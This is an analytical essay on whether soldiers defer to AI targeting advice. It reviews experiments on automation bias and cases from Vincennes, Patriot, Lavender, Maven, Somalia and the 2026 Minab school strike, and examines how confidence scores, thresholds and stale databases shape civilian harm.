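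Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot, but their figures suggest the opposite. They report that with clear video, trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% when they should have shot. Half the strangers were armed, so those rates imply an overall accuracy of 82.5%, but the actual figure was 77.6%.

The numbers fit if 96.1% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9% the share of decisions to shoot that were right. In that case, the trainees shot about 40% of the unarmed people and held fire on about 3% of the armed ones. The results for the blurred clips also fit this reading, under which the trainees shot about half of the unarmed people. Many of these mistakes involved an oddly shaped camera that looked like a weapon, a case where a correct label should have helped.

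Ignoring the labels was nevertheless reasonable, because they were wrong half the time and the researchers had warned the trainees that they could be wrong. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the warning may have discouraged the trainees from using the labels, and that people may prefer what they can see for themselves.

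The trainees' own accounts gave a different impression. With blurred video, trainees said in 38% of responses that a correct label had helped and in 45% that an incorrect one had hurt. They also remained confident when their decisions were wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use labels that are right about 80% of the time and show the software's confidence.

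### Whether rubber-stamping is still a danger

The experiments show that soldiers don't automatically defer to advice just because it comes from a machine, contrary to a common assumption. Many critics fear that officers will approve targeting software's recommendations without checking them, and officers could still do so for other reasons. Press reports have described approvals within seconds in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong.

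One objection is that people behave more carefully when they know researchers are studying them, which could easily hide careless approval. This is a weaker explanation for why Israeli personnel preferred human advice, since both the group that saw AI advice and the group that saw human advice were in a study. They might have thought researchers expected skepticism about AI, but there is no direct evidence of this.

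The experiments' light workload is a more serious problem. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, and neither set a quota. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, suggests that the reported quick checks of targets came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

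Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If one officer had to review every target, the time available for each would fall from more than three days to 12 minutes in a ten-hour shift. Soldiers who show an aversion to algorithms in a survey might still approve the system's targets because they have no time to check them and a commander expects a certain number.

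The West Point experiment also required respondents to identify the aircraft before they saw the advice, so they could not accept it without first forming their own judgment. An officer who receives a finished recommendation may never form one. Asking for an independent answer first might be a good safeguard in real targeting, but it makes the experiment a poor test of how people respond to advice when that step is missing.

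Finally, the advice was too unreliable to encourage much dependence. In both the West Point and the Australian experiments it was right about half the time, no better than chance on a two-way question. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row has much more reason to stop checking it than a cadet who has seen ten pictures.

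A better test would give officers a quota to meet and a long series of recommendations, mostly right but with a few planted errors. Some officers, chosen at random, would see a confidence score for each target, and others would see the source data. Researchers could then count how many planted errors each group approved and how many sound recommendations it rejected.

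## What is known from systems used in war

Operators in war face deadlines, fear and fatigue that survey experiments lack, but the records are much poorer. Investigators can sometimes establish what a system measured, but less often what the screen showed about certainty or whether the operator looked at it. Armies also keep many of their findings secret. The oldest case is the best documented.

### An airliner labeled "assumed enemy"

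On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system had taped the radar data and the operators' actions, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation could compare what the system measured with what the crew reported:

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports |
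|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing | Descending toward the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Higher, and increasing |
| Transponder | Civilian code | A code the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official report supports a weaker claim, that Aegis's measurements were consistent with an airliner. Aegis never labeled the track as one. The track's label was "unknown, assumed enemy", under a standing procedure for aircraft taking off from Iran. This label combined a lack of evidence with a cautious rule, and the captain could not tell from it how much each had contributed.

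The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's course and speed but not its altitude. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small display and compare it with earlier readings. Fisher and Kingma (2001) describe another possible source of the error. The airliner's track number changed when two ships' tracks for it merged, and the old number passed to a different aircraft, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read the wrong altitude. The military transponder code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the query aimed at the airport after the airliner took off.

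One officer did tell the captain the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and he acknowledged it. The captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led some of the crew to distort the data unconsciously.

The crew of the *Vincennes* seem to have misread correct data more than they rejected correct advice, although people often cite the case as one of disuse. A confidence score would not have helped much, because the radar's altitude readings were accurate and would have deserved a high score. The word "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol might have helped more, and Fogarty's report recommended looking for ways to show altitude on the large screens.

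### Aircraft that Patriot classified as missiles

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot's software had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software based this classification on how the object flew, using criteria broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have.

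The crew sent a friend-or-foe query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters through another battery. They believed a missile was coming for them, had about a minute to decide, and followed the rules for self-defense. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

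The board's published findings don't describe any sign of doubt on the screen, but they also don't reproduce the display, so it may have shown some. Even a score for how well the track matched the missile criteria might have been high, because the criteria were the problem. To be useful, the display would have needed to show how often a track like this one, in this airspace, was really a missile.

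The likelihood that a track Patriot labeled as a missile really was one depended heavily on how rare missiles were compared with aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, during which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false missile tracks, nearly as many as the real ones. The panel also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. On April 2, 2003, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its operators took for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

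Both shootings count as misuse, but a crew would need unusual confidence in their own judgment to hold fire when they have a minute to act, no transponder reply and a plain "missile" label.

### Ratings of people in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly rates people instead of tracks. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

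The officers said that the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% were correctly identified. Because the sample included only marked people, 90% is a positive predictive value. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. The check did not measure how many militants the software missed, and its result depends on who counts as a militant. One source told Abraham that the training data had included some civil defense workers.

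Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man. That check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man with the same name as a militant. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, which a team of ten could finish in under three days. At 20 minutes each, the same team would need more than 50 days, working around the clock.

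The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Nobody has published what the screen looked like, so outsiders can't check either account against it. They also can't tell whether the officer making the 20-second check saw the person's rating or only a name on a list.

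Kahn and colleagues doubt that approvals took only seconds. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* report by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This explains the pace differently but doesn't rule out short checks, because an officer might see little left to check if commanders had already decided that a rating above some level was good enough.

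A clearer display or better training might help if officers were deferring to the machine against orders, but if they were carrying out a policy, the remedy has to start with the people who set that policy. Shereshevsky notes that legal scholars often assume, without empirical evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations. His own survey experiment found aversion to such advice.

### How a threshold becomes policy

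Abraham's sources said that the number of people on the list kept changing, because it depended on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. The effect is easy to calculate if the ratings are well calibrated. Suppose that 10,000 people have ratings of 90 or more, that there are 10,000 more in each band of ten points below that, and that the shares of mistakes are as follows (all of this is invented):

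| Lowest rating marked | People marked | Marked by mistake | Share wrong, whole list | Share wrong, lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 15% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 15% | 25% |
| 60 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 35% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 doubles the list and quadruples the mistakes, though the software is as good as before. A sample taken when the threshold was 80 would have found the list 90% correct, but that figure would no longer hold once a commander moved the threshold. Even at 80, that figure would be too high for the people near the bottom of the list, 15% of whom are there by mistake.

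A threshold also sets how heavily one kind of mistake counts against the other, whether or not anyone intends it to. If nobody checks further, the rule for when to act on an alert implies that a threshold of 80% treats a wrongful death as four times as bad as a missed militant (80 ÷ 20), and a threshold of 60% treats it as one and a half times as bad (60 ÷ 40). A commander who moves the threshold changes this weighting for thousands of people at once, and an officer who sees only the resulting list can't tell that it has changed.

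Showing the rating with each name would let an officer spend longer checking a person rated 62 than one rated 95, provided the officer had the time and authority to reject names. A higher minimum rating would protect people even when the officer was rushed.

Shereshevsky raises a separate concern about software that produces many targets, which would remain even if every target were lawful. Armies have often attacked fewer targets than the law allows, partly because they couldn't find more. He and Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a software-assisted strike is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, which would set a threshold on harm as well as on confidence.

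### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The US military's Maven began as a program to recognize objects in drone video and grew into the Maven Smart System. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people using it could match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq invasion that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, the Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are two years old, so the current version may well be better. An operator would most want to know how often the software's labels are wrong, and the figures leave this unclear. If 60% is the share of objects the software finds, it misses 40 of every 100, and any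 share of its labels could be wrong. If 60% is the share of its labels that are right, 40 of every 100 labels are wrong. The large drop in bad weather suggests that a single figure for overall reliability would mislead an operator on a foggy day.

Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg report, described a display with yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and places that troops must not strike. Public accounts don't establish what scores operators see beside the boxes, or who sets the threshold for drawing a box.

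Maven now also makes recommendations that depend on more than recognizing an object. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how it combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery and intercepted communications into a shared picture, then suggested which unit should strike and with what munitions. Combining sources can make an identification more certain, but a recommendation may also depend on several things all being true. For example, it might depend on the object being a truck, the truck belonging to the enemy and the truck still being in the same place. If each has an independent probability of 90%, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. An operator deciding whether to strike needs that combined probability, but the label "truck, 0.9" gives only the first of the three.

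A strike in Syria illustrates the difference between recognizing an object and identifying a target. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the survivor, Barakat, said he was being driven home from work at an olive press. His two companions died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

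Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book *Project Maven*. The software had correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was about who was inside, which a confidence score for "vehicle" could not have shown.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military introduced Maven's recognition software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the investigation published by the casualty monitor Airwars, takes this date from Manson's reporting. The models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the location at least matched their training data. Colin Carroll, who led the integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

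Airwars and the Intercept compared alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives their figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

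This rise does not show that Maven, let alone its display, caused the extra deaths. Most of the increase matches the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the later 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose. The fractions imply an increase from roughly 9 of 64 strikes to a little over 30 of 153, which could easily be chance (p is about 0.2 to 0.3).

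The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The declaration relaxed the earlier requirement of near certainty that strikes there would not harm civilians. People far senior to the operator set this threshold too. The same video and score could justify a strike under the new rule but not under the old one.

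Maven could still have contributed, for example by finding more targets and so allowing more strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. To test the effect of the display, researchers would need to know what the software detected in each strike, what score it gave and what the operator did next. The comparison shows no sign of a fall in harm, which is some evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer.

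### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes satellite images showing that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

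The main account of the software's role comes from Bloomberg, whose sources were familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes it. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The sources said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, but did not say that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

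Newser reports that former officials who spoke to Semafor blamed human mistakes, not an algorithm. The two accounts are compatible, because people failed to correct the record, the software passed the error on in a recommendation, and other people accepted the recommendation. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame.

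A recognition score could not have revealed this error, because it was in a database and not in the sensor data. But the age of a record can be a reason to doubt it. Suppose that 1% of military sites change use each year. A record that was correct ten years ago then has about a 90% chance of still being correct (0.99 to the tenth power), so roughly 96 of 1,000 such records would be wrong. Greater confidence in the match between a map position and the record would not reduce that number. The real rate is unknown, but a display could at least show when someone last checked the site.

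Central Command's staff apparently had such a warning. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

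If these anonymous accounts are right, Minab is the clearest known case from war of people seeing a sign of uncertainty and going ahead anyway. But the warnings were about old intelligence, not about a school. The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Commanders could therefore have seen the warnings without seeing the analyst's note.

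If most targets on the list carried the same alert about old data, the alert couldn't help anyone pick out the school. Published accounts don't give the number of alerts. A specific message such as "possible school, last checked 2019" would have been much harder to dismiss, and staff could have checked that site first. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images had shown a playground and sports markings for years.

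Image recognition could have helped here as a check on the database. Software that examined recent pictures might have scored the building as more likely a school than a barracks, and that conflict with the database would have been a useful warning. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also summarizing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, but it still can't correct the official databases by itself.

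As of October 23, 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so it isn't publicly known whether any confidence score appeared beside the school or what the person who approved the strike looked at. Maven's new flags will give more warnings to commanders who reportedly bypassed the old ones. Requiring someone to resolve each flag before a strike would slow the work but make the warnings much harder to skip.
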